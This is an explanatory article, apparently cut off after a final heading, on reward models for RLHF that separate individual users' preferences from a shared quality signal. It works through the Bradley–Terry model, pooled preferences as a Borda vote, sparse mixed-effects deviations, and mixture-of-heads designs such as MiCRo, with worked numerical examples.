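# Reward models that separate individual users' preferences from a shared quality signal

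## What one reward score learns when people disagree

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to give higher scores to responses that people prefer, and then use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for steering a language model toward answers people like. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally have the language model write answers and adjust it toward the ones that score well.

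RLHF, which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, is now one of several training stages. Others include instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Lambert, RLHF is now used largely to teach style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People seem most likely to disagree about these, but the usual reward model gives each response a single score for everyone.

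### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, each recording that a particular person preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a reason and a new date. The other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The rater picks the first. Raters don't have to score either response, because the scores are estimated when the reward model is fitted to the comparisons.

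The standard way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score. The model sets

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding the same amount to every response's score for a prompt changes no prediction. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person choosing adds a random error to each score and picks the response with the larger total.

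To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss over all the comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected:

Loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum behind that average if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the current scores are most wrong. The function r is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a number.

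In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

average score − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. In theory, the best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. With β = 1, if one response scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. The chatbot's behavior therefore reflects whatever ranking the reward model has learned. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate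 reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula and treats disagreement the same way.

### One choice for all, or one per user

These formulas do not include the person who made the comparison. A pooled reward model is trained on everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, explain that this assumes the probability of preferring y over y′ is the average of that probability over all users. The model treats the population as one user with its average opinion. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe two users, one of whom prefers a formal response to a casual one while the other prefers the reverse. The pooled model gives the two responses nearly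 the same score and serves neither user.

Barreto and colleagues give an example in which 51% of users prefer the first of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. It can also alternate between the answers in proportion to how many users prefer each one, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

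A single reward score doesn't distinguish users who disagree from users who are nearly indifferent. If 51% of users firmly prefer the first of two answers and 49% firmly prefer the second, the Bradley–Terry model learns a lead of log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, which is nearly a tie. It learns the same lead if every user is nearly indifferent and picks the first answer 51% of the time. Pooled comparisons of the two answers look identical in both cases, but knowing who the user is helps predict their choice a great deal in the first case and doesn't help in the second.

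Barreto and colleagues use a small game to show how much knowing the user helps. A player chooses between two responses, and a randomly drawn user judges the choice. Let z be the probability that this user prefers response 1. If the player chooses before learning who the user is, the best policy is to pick the response with higher average support, which succeeds with probability max(E z, 1 − E z), where E is the average over users. If the player learns who the user is first, the best success rate is the average of max(z, 1 − z) over users, which is never lower.

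If two equally large groups prefer response 1 to response 2 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, showing response 1 to everyone satisfies 55% of users on average. Choosing for each user instead means showing response 1 to the first group and response 2 to the second, which satisfies 90% and 80% of them, or 85% overall. The remaining 15% comes from inconsistency in users' own choices, which no reward model can predict.

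Since max(z, 1 − z) equals 1/2 + |z − 1/2|, the general gain from knowing the user is

E|z − 1/2| − |E z − 1/2|.

In the example this is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The gain is zero exactly when no two groups of users fall on opposite sides of 1/2. If the groups preferred response 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, response 1 would be the better choice for both, and identifying the user would add nothing. For a single choice between two responses, disagreement matters only when it is about which response is better, not how much better it is. In the 51/49 case with firm preferences, the gain is 0.49, close to the maximum of one half. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that the system knows each user's z exactly, whereas in practice it has to estimate z from a handful of comparisons.

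### Pooling as a vote

With more than two responses, it is less clear what the pooled score represents. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general reproduce the choices of a mixed population, even when every individual follows the formula. Suppose half the users score responses a, b and c at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half score them at 0, 2 and 0. In the pooled data, a and b tie, and b beats c 88% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry score that fit both results would predict that a also beats c 88% of the time, but a actually beats c 74% of the time, so the trained scores are a compromise that cannot match all three rates.

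Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how a single reward score compromises between raters who disagree. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled data from all raters ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the average probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to an alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to assign any score to any response.

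Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of reader, who judge short, medium and long summaries. For simplicity, we assume each reader always chooses the summary they score higher and picks at random when the scores tie.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from reader A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Score from reader B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Score from reader C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
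| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, but a pooled reward model ranks it first because it has the highest Borda count. Two of the three readers prefer it to each alternative, and the comparisons don't record how strongly A wants a long summary or B a short one. In the original version, where readers choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the medium summary still comes first but wins only 50.3% of its comparisons against the other two, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how people choose.

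A Borda count does not always side with the majority either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting rules in machine learning, points out that it can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. If 60% of raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a, then a wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. But b wins 40% of its comparisons with a and all of those with c, an average of 70%, so b takes first place. Without the comparisons involving c, a would have won. The majority could also make a win by falsely ranking b last, which would lower b's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues count this incentive to misreport among the practical problems with pooling.

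Small changes in which other responses are compared can change how a reward model ranks two responses. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. They found similar behavior in a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda count ranked first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a moderate change in how often each answer served as the alternative moved it out of first place.

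Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average score when raters' departures from the average resemble well-behaved random noise, with the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people or matter enormously to a few. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot has customers who mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the minority who need it. Without information about the raters, no method is guaranteed to recover the average score, however many comparisons it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the average may not be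 the right target.

They also measured an effect of hidden context in real data, where the hidden variable was the instruction given to raters. Raters had picked the more helpful response in one half of a dataset and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for a model trained on both halves. The paper's proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. The range can show that a response is divisive, but not which user would like it.

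### Splitting the score

A personalized reward model, whose score depends on the user as well as on the prompt and response, can do that. The most direct approach would train a separate model for each person, but few people will ever supply enough comparisons. Much of what makes a response good is presumably common to nearly everyone anyway. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, give the example of an AI agent that plans a day in Tokyo. One user may want museums and another an anime-themed route, but both want a plan that is coherent and complete. This suggests writing the score of user u as a sum:

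r_u(x, y) = s(x, y) + d_u(x, y).

Here s is the quality signal shared by all users, and d_u is the individual deviation, the difference between user u's score and s. Training a model to hold such different sources of a judgment in separate parts is called disentanglement. Some designs use this sum explicitly, while others give each user a few weights on a shared set of learned properties.

In the earlier example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives response 1 a lead of 2.20 in the first group and −1.39 in the second. If s is the average of the two, it contributes a lead of 0.41, and the deviations are +1.79 and −1.79. A pooled reward model would learn a lead of 0.20, because response 1 wins 55% of comparisons overall, so a pooled score is not necessarily the shared quality signal. The comparisons also don't determine whether s should be the average, since moving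 any amount from s into everyone's deviation leaves every prediction unchanged.

### New users and the data

A seen user is someone whose comparisons helped train the shared part of the model. Any other user is unseen, though the system usually has some information about them. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines unseen users as people who are absent from training but supply a few preference examples afterwards. In adaptation, the system keeps the shared part fixed and fits only the user-specific part to those examples. For someone who has supplied no examples, it can use the shared part alone or guess from other information, such as a written profile. Barreto and colleagues treat prediction for seen users on new prompts and prediction for any user in the population as separate problems, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second.

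Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Most of the comparisons come from four datasets, which differ in whether each "user" is a real person.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and language models, and links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a survey profile. The participants span 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that builds on the dataset, but each contributed little data. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, a user seen in training has about nine comparisons for training.

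Reddit TL;DR, by contrast, has many judgments from each of a few people. Each example contains a Reddit post, two candidate summaries, a worker's choice between them and a label identifying the worker. Cai and colleagues dropped workers with fewer than 50 judgments, which left 40 workers with about 3,750 judgments each.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight responses each. Ten existing reward models score every response, and each simulated user's preferences are a different weighted mix of the ten scores. The researchers do not present these users as a faithful picture of human behavior.

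UltraFeedback is a large general collection of prompts and responses. Barreto and colleagues used a version with 60,829 training examples and added their own simulated users. Some of these users are formulas that reward or penalize features such as length, and others are existing reward models that stand in for groups of people.

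## A common score plus sparse individual deviations

Researchers split a person's score for an item into a common part and an individual deviation several years before they applied the idea to language models. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) did so for crowdsourcing sites, which show people two items at a time and ask, for example, which face looks older or which college they would rather attend. It builds on HodgeRank, an earlier method that gives each item a single score, chosen so that the differences between scores match everyone's answers as closely as possible. No set of scores can account for a cycle, in which the crowd prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Xu and colleagues suspected that such cycles come partly from differing tastes and partly from careless clicking, so they let each person's scores deviate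 from the common ones.

### Admitting deviations one user at a time

In their model, user u's answer to a comparison of items i and j is

answer = (s_i + d_ui) − (s_j + d_uj) + b_u + noise,

where +1 means that u chose i and −1 means that u chose j. As before, s is the common score and d_u is the user's deviation from it. The extra term b_u is position bias, the user's tendency to click the same side of the screen whatever it shows.

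Without some restriction, each user's deviations would simply fit the noise in that user's answers. Xu and colleagues assume that most people follow the common score, and they penalize departures from it:

penalty = sum over users of ( ‖d_u‖ + |b_u| ).

The length ‖d_u‖ is the square root of the sum of user u's squared deviations over all items. A penalty on this length grows in proportion to it, even near zero, so a user's deviations stay at exactly zero unless they improve the fit by more than the penalty they add. Squaring the length would make the penalty negligible near zero, and everyone would have at least a small deviation. Statisticians call a solution with many exact zeros sparse.

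The algorithm that fits the model, Linearized Bregman iteration, produces a whole series of solutions in one run. It begins with the HodgeRank score and no deviations, and keeps a running total z_u for each user. Each round has three steps:

1. Refit the common score to the answers after subtracting the current deviations.
2. Add a small fraction of user u's remaining prediction errors to z_u, item by item.
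3. Leave d_u at zero while ‖z_u‖ is at most 1. Beyond that, set d_u = κ(1 − 1/‖z_u‖) z_u, where κ is a large constant.

Position bias has its own running total and follows the same rule. Under this rule, users acquire deviations one after another, usually starting with those who differ most from the crowd. If the algorithm ran long enough, every user would have a deviation and the model would fit noise. Xu and colleagues stop it at the point where cross-validation, which tests predictions on comparisons held out from training, gives the lowest error.

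Suppose users A1 and A2 score three responses 3, 1 and 0, user B scores them 1, 3 and 0, and all three report the exact differences between their scores. The algorithm starts from the average scores, 2.33, 1.67 and 0. On each of the first two responses, the average differs from A1's and A2's scores by 0.67 and from B's by 1.33, so B's running total grows twice as fast and reaches the threshold first. B then gets a deviation, and the common score no longer has to fit B's answers. If κ is large, the common score moves to 3, 1, 0 and B's deviation to −2, +2, 0. That leaves no errors, so A1 and A2 never get deviations.

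How soon a user gets a deviation also depends on how many comparisons they have made, because every answer adds to the running total. In one dataset, 340 people made about 26 comparisons each among 261 colleges, and only seven had personal deviations at the stopping point. According to Xu and colleagues, others seemed to deviate a good deal but had made too few comparisons for the algorithm to pick them out. A deviation of zero can therefore mean that someone agrees with the crowd or that they have answered few questions.

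Two years later, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, made two changes that bring the model closer to a reward model. They replaced the squared error with formulas suited to two-way choices, including Bradley–Terry, and they computed scores from features of the items. A movie, for example, has 18 possible genre labels. If φ_i lists the features of item i, then user u's score for it is

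s_i + d_ui = (w + v_u) · φ_i,

where w holds the common weights and v_u the user's adjustments to them. This model can score a movie that nobody in the training data has rated. Its path starts from zero instead of the HodgeRank score, and in the movie data the common preference appears first, followed by the deviations.

### How much the deviations helped

In 2018, Xu and colleagues compared the extended model with HodgeRank on simulated users and three real datasets. The table shows each method's average error rate on held-out comparisons (100% minus pairwise accuracy).

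| Data | HodgeRank | Common score plus deviations (Bradley–Terry version) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated users, 20 items | 31.0% | 18.0% |
| 420 people's ratings of 100 movies | 43.6% | 32.8% |
| Quality of distorted versions of one image | 18.7% | 7.1% |
| 340 people's choices among 261 colleges | 31.1% | 25.6% |

The movie comparisons come from MovieLens, a public dataset of ratings from 1 to 5. Each pair of movies that a user rated differently counted as one comparison. Other methods that learn one ranking for everybody did not close the gap. The best of them on the movie and image data, a form of gradient-boosted decision trees, got about 42% of the movie comparisons and 15% of the image comparisons wrong. In the simulated and movie tests, every test comparison included at least one item absent from training. The researchers held out items but not people, so the results apply only to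 users who appeared in training.

The 2016 experiments support the same conclusion. In one, 94 volunteers made 14,011 comparisons of 30 photographs, judging which person was older. Adding deviations and position bias cut the test error from 0.57 to 0.45. These figures appear to be average squared errors, on a scale where predicting 0 every time would score 1, so they are not comparable with the percentages above.

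Xu and colleagues also sorted the MovieLens users into 21 occupation groups and gave each a deviation. The common preference favored drama, comedy, romance and animation. Farmers, artists and tradespeople departed from it first, while homemakers, writers and the self-employed departed last. The researchers took this to suggest that homemakers, writers and unemployed people, who may have more free time, make up much of the site's audience. This explanation is a guess. A group with few ratings would also tend to depart late, so the order alone doesn't show that writers share the common taste.

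Some of the improvement in prediction comes from modeling position bias rather than taste. Several people in the image study chose the left-hand image every time, one of them in all 96 comparisons. The researchers traced this to a website setting that selected the left button by default. HodgeRank has no term for such behavior, so the improvement over it combines the gains from modeling taste and position bias. The gain from modeling position bias may be large, since the ten people with the strongest bias in the college data supplied about a sixth of all the comparisons.

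The original linear model also confused position bias with personal taste. Nine of the first ten people it singled out for personal taste in the image study had clicked one side almost every time. A linear model can predict +1 for every pair only if a personal deviation cancels the common score, leaving just the position bias. The Bradley–Terry version needs only a large position bias, which pushes every predicted probability close to 1.

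The assumption that most people follow the common score exactly seems more reasonable for guessing ages than for judging chatbot responses, where many people probably differ a little. *iSplit LBI* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) relaxes this assumption by dividing each user's deviation into a strong part, which is zero for most users, and a weak part, which any user can have but which carries a squared penalty. It also allows the answer "I can't decide." The model predicted 77.9% of answers correctly in an age-guessing dataset and 64.9% in the college data, compared with 74.1% and 55.2% for the best method that used one ranking for everyone. Most of the gain in the college data came from predicting when people would be undecided, an answer that ordinary pairwise comparisons do not include.

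*Learning Personalized Attribute Preference via Multi-task AUC Optimization* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds a group level between the common score and the individual deviations. Its model predicts how people label images, such as whether a shoe looks comfortable, and each person's score is the sum of a consensus, a group deviation and a personal deviation. Each level has its own penalty, and only people who disagree markedly with both the consensus and their group get a personal deviation.

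In a recent application to language models, everyone deviates, but only in how they use the rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, first trained a pooled reward model on PRISM, then fitted a multiplier and an offset that convert its scores into each person's ratings from 0 to 100. The method pulls both numbers toward the population average. A person's own estimate gets the weight

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² measures how much people really differ and V how uncertain the estimate is, so people with little data stay close to the average. The typical error on held-out ratings fell by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points, while pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3%. Accuracy could hardly have changed, because multiplying all of a person's scores by a positive number and adding an offset never alters which of two responses scores higher.

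### Why the split is not unique

The proof that comparisons cannot settle the split is short. Take any common score s with deviations d_u, let g be any function of the prompt and response, and define

s′ = s + g, and d′_u = d_u − g for every user u.

Then s′ + d′_u = s + d_u, so every user's scores stay the same and the two models fit any comparisons equally well, provided the deviations are flexible enough to absorb g. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2019), in *Communication-efficient integrative regression in high-dimensions*, point out the same problem in statistical studies that combine similar datasets.

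Neither more comparisons nor other kinds of judgment would settle the split between the common score and individual deviations, because it would remain open even if every user's scores were known exactly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a related problem, that comparisons alone cannot determine both a response's average score and the spread around it. It proposes collecting outside information on how likely each response is to clear two fixed thresholds. These anchors could help determine users' scores, but not how to divide them into common and individual parts.

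In practice the penalty settles the matter by favoring the split with the smallest deviations. What counts as smallest depends on the penalty. For users A1, A2 and B there are two natural candidates:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Common score | 2.33, 1.67, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Deviations of A1 and A2 | +0.67, −0.67, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Deviations of B | −1.33, +1.33, 0 | −2, +2, 0 |
| Sum of squared deviations | 5.33 | 8 |
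| Sum of absolute deviations | 5.33 | 4 |

A squared penalty makes the common score s the mean of the users' scores, because the derivative of the sum of (r_u − s)² is zero only when the deviations add up to zero. An absolute-value penalty makes it the median. Raising s slightly moves it closer to every user who scores the response higher and away from every user who scores it lower by the same amount, so the total stops falling once there are as many users above s as below it. Here the median is the taste of the majority. The unsquared length in the 2016 model also favors the majority, with a total of 2.83 for the median and 3.77 for the mean.

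Both splits reproduce the scores of A1, A2 and B exactly, but they give different scores to a new user, who gets only the common score. The first response leads the second by 0.67 points with the mean and by 2 points with the median. If B scored the second response 6 instead of 3, the mean would become 2.33, 2.67, 0 and rank B's favorite first, while the median would stay at 3, 1, 0.

Penalizing the common score as well changes the answer again. Ollier and Viallon (2015), in *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso*, studied absolute-value penalties on both parts, with medical subgroups in place of users. They showed that the common part is then the median of the subgroups' values and some added zeros, with the ratio of the two penalties setting the number of zeros. With two added zeros, the common score in the original example becomes 1, 1, 0, which ties the first two responses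 even though no user is indifferent between them.

Maity and colleagues find drawbacks in both the mean and the median. A single outlier shifts the mean. The median resists outliers, but when the datasets differ widely it is just the estimate from the middle one, so adding datasets doesn't make it more accurate. Maity and colleagues propose replacing each squared deviation x² with min(x², η²), which in effect leaves out anyone further than η from the bulk. In the example, η = 1 gives the majority's scores and η = 3 gives the mean. This may be a sensible way to combine studies of cancer cell lines, which is how they use it, but when it is applied to people, whoever sets η decides whose taste counts toward the shared quality signal.

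### Shared does not mean correct

Whichever penalty developers choose, "quality" in these models means what raters have in common. Suppose every rater gives an extra half point to the longer of two equally good responses. The common score includes that half point whether it is the mean or the median. Moving the half point into the deviations wouldn't change any predictions, but the penalty discourages it because every user would then need a deviation.

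Biases of this kind do occur. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a modest but consistent preference for longer responses in human preference data, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters also favor responses that match a user's beliefs. Personalization does not correct a bias that everyone shares, because no user's comparisons contradict it. Removing all of the effect of length can do harm, since a longer response is sometimes more informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which two methods for doing this lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer response.

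The age-guessing study shows more directly that a shared ranking can be wrong, because every face has a true age. The common ranking ranked a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old. One user, whose ranking differed greatly from the common one, put those two faces in the right order. Another user's ranking was largely the reverse of everyone else's, and Xu and colleagues recommend removing that person from the data. Both users have large deviations, and we know the first was right about that pair only because we can check the true ages, which we can't do for subjective questions put to a chatbot.

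## Training a general model first and group models second

Few people make enough comparisons to show how their preferences differ from the shared quality signal, but people with similar tastes can together provide enough to model a difference they have in common. Several designs for language models therefore distinguish groups of people, or components of preference, instead of individuals. They train first on plentiful general data, then on scarcer data about who prefers what.

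### One model per domain

An early version comes from Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They distinguish general preferences, which nearly everyone shares, from customized ones, which belong to a subgroup or a situation. Someone who asks about the top movies may want an analysis of the acting at a film seminar but the commercial side at a business event. Training has three stages:

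1. Take a language model, in most of the experiments LLaMA-7B.
2. Turn it into a reward model with general comparisons, mainly about which response is more helpful or more harmless.
3. Train a separate copy further on the comparisons for each domain.

Cheng and colleagues built the domain comparisons without human annotators. They took 13,000 instructions from an existing dataset and had ChatGPT answer each one as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk show host and a poet. In each domain, the matching answer counts as preferred to the others, which gave 52,000 comparisons. Some of these labels mean little. For example, when asked for a ten-word sentence beginning "I love", ChatGPT wrote about exploring new places with friends as the researcher and about spending time with family and friends as the manager.

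Training a general model first improved the domain models, which averaged 83.1% pairwise accuracy in their own domains, compared with 77.9% for models trained on domain data alone. Accuracy was lowest in business, at 78.2%, and highest in entertainment, at 88.3%.

The last stage also erased some of what the general stage had taught. To limit this, Cheng and colleagues tried adding an imitation loss:

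Loss = Bradley–Terry loss + μ × imitation loss.

The imitation loss is low when the network, used as a language model, gives the preferred response a high probability. It is meant to keep the network able to write good answers, in the hope that the network will also keep its general ability to judge them. The results in the table are averages over the four domains.

| Test | Before customizing | After, no imitation loss | After, μ = 0.1 | After, μ = 1 |
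|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73.0% | 71.3% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Harmlessness | 72.5% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| WebGPT (answers rated by people) | 64.0% | 60.7% | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4-LLM (answers rated by GPT-4) | 90.8% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| The model's own domain | – | 83.1% | 82.9% | 78.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend μ = 0.1 and say it significantly protects general ability, but their final accuracies don't support this. That setting recovered 0.1 points of helpfulness accuracy and made the drop on GPT-4-LLM slightly worse. Setting μ to 1 recovered about half of the lost helpfulness accuracy but lowered domain accuracy by four points. Adding WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM data to the general stage worked better on GPT-4-LLM, cutting the drop from 5.4 points to 0.3, but the drop on WebGPT stayed at 3.4 points.

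Cheng and colleagues also trained a fifth model, which had the worst result and is left out of the averages, to prefer the dataset's original answers to ChatGPT's four. It reached 92.1% on its own comparisons, but its accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell from 90.8% to 33.1%, so it ranked most of those pairs backwards. The original answers came from GPT-3, an older system, and the model may simply have learned to prefer the weaker system's answers.

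Customizing a model to individual users can do similar damage. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on single users' preferences. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%, a drop they call the personalization tax. The drop was small on Reddit TL;DR, where the five workers they studied mostly agreed with one another, and large for simulated users who disagreed more sharply. In both studies, the same weights store both the shared quality signal and the customization, so the later training can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

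### Finding groups without labels

Cheng and colleagues knew the domain of every comparison, but most preference data has no such label. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, tried to recover hidden groups from the comparisons alone. Their model has several reward heads, each standing for one group, and a router, a small network that gives the heads weights summing to 1 for each prompt. The heads all use the features of an existing reward model, which stays frozen. The first stage minimizes

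Loss = − average of log Σ_k f_k(x) σ(r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻)) + 0.5 × average of Σ_k f_k(x) log f_k(x),

where r_k(x, y) is the score from head k and f_k(x) is that head's weight. The first term is low when the weighted average of the heads' predictions matches the raters' choices. The second is lowest when all weights are equal, which stops one head from taking over.

Shen and colleagues justify the extra heads with a theorem that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when the population is a mixture. Suppose there are K groups, and each makes up at least a share ρ of the raters for every prompt. Let p_k be the probability that someone in group k prefers the first response, and q the one prediction that a pooled model makes for everybody. Compared with a model that knows each rater's group, the pooled model has an extra loss equal to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence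 of q from p_k. A standard inequality says that each divergence is at least 2(p_k − q)², so

extra loss ≥ 2ρK × (variance of p_k across the groups),

averaged over prompts and pairs of responses. For two equal groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the bound is 0.245 and the actual extra loss is 0.275. More data or a larger network would not reduce it.

The paper writes the variance in terms of score differences instead of probabilities, and in that form the bound can fail. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one scores a response 4 points higher than another response while the other group scores it 4 points lower. The bound then implies a loss of at least 32, but a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of only 0.69.

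The theorem also gives MiCRo only limited support, because it compares the pooled model with one that is given the rater's group, and MiCRo's first stage isn't given the group. If the prompt reveals nothing about the rater, the first stage can do no better in the example than predict 55%, as the pooled model does. But it can fit combinations of win rates that no single score can, such as the 50%, 88% and 74% in the earlier example of responses a, b and c.

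It is also unclear whether the heads correspond to real groups. A near tie on one pair can mean either that raters disagree or that they are indifferent, so evidence of groups has to come from patterns across many pairs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that different mixtures of Bradley–Terry models can produce identical data. But it also cites a result that the data almost always determine a mixture of two groups if there are at least five items and raters compare every pair. Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so MiCRo has to rely on the assumption that the same few heads apply across prompts.

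Richer feedback might help separate hidden subgroups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes an argument that two-way choices can contain too little information to do this, and that researchers should collect three-way choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when comparisons can distinguish lasting differences between people from forced choices by people with no real preference.

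### Routing by a written criterion

MiCRo's second stage keeps the heads fixed and retrains the router on comparisons that come with some context c. In the experiments this is a sentence about what the user wants, such as clear and easy-to-follow instructions. The stage minimizes the average of

Σ_k f_k(x, c) L_k + τ × (distance from the previous weights),

where L_k is the Bradley–Terry loss of head k on the comparison and the distance is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best new weights have a simple form. Multiply each head's previous weight by e^(−L_k/τ), then rescale the results so they sum to 1. The router learns to predict these weights from the prompt and the context.

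Since e^(−L_k) is the probability that head k assigned to the user's actual choice, the multiplier is that probability raised to the power 1/τ. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less, so the power is at least 1,000. If two heads start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 90% and 80% to the user's choice, practically all the weight goes to the first. The method therefore comes close to picking the single best head for each training comparison.

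Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on two datasets in which responses are judged by several criteria. HelpSteer2 has five, including correctness and verbosity, and they used nine from RPR, including scientific rigor and humor. They turned each criterion into comparisons and mixed these together for the first stage, so the disagreement in the data is between criteria rather than between people. Some heads specialized. One of the ten trained on RPR was right on 100% of the clarity comparisons and 33% of the creativity ones, while another was right on 28% of the clarity comparisons and 90% of the creativity ones.

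| Training data | Test data | Single reward head | MiCRo with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K, a large general collection | RPR | 80.0% | 81.1% |

The 16-point gain in the second row is largely due to a weak baseline. The single head trained on RPR's own contradictory comparisons did worse on RPR than single heads trained on other data, and MiCRo beat those heads by 3.8 points and 1.0 point. In the last two rows, only the criteria are new and no real person's comparisons were held out, though Shen and colleagues call this a test on unseen users.

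Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, retrained the same architecture on Reddit questions from four broad fields (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) to find out what the heads represent. MiCRo's router gave all heads nearly equal weight for every question, as the second term of its loss encourages. The paper's own variant trains the router to concentrate each prompt's weight on few heads while using all heads about equally overall, and it penalizes heads that score responses alike. In this variant, 85% of the questions most strongly routed to a head came from that head's main field, compared with 50% for MiCRo. Its overall accuracy was 70.2%, about two points below MiCRo's.

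The specialized heads were also much easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues trained both models on preference-700K, then adjusted only their routers, using 50 comparisons for each of seven RPR criteria. MiCRo's accuracy rose by 9.4 points to 53.3%, and the variant's by 25.8 points to 72.1%. On simulated users from PersonalLLM, the variant gained 2.5 points and MiCRo lost 0.9.

A single reward head trained on preference-700K scored 45.2% in this test, compared with 80.0% in Shen and colleagues' test. The most likely reason is that Shen and colleagues put the written criterion in the prompt, where any reward model can use it. If so, much of the accuracy in their transfer tests comes from stating the criterion rather than the mixture.

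### Specialists for common and rare preferences

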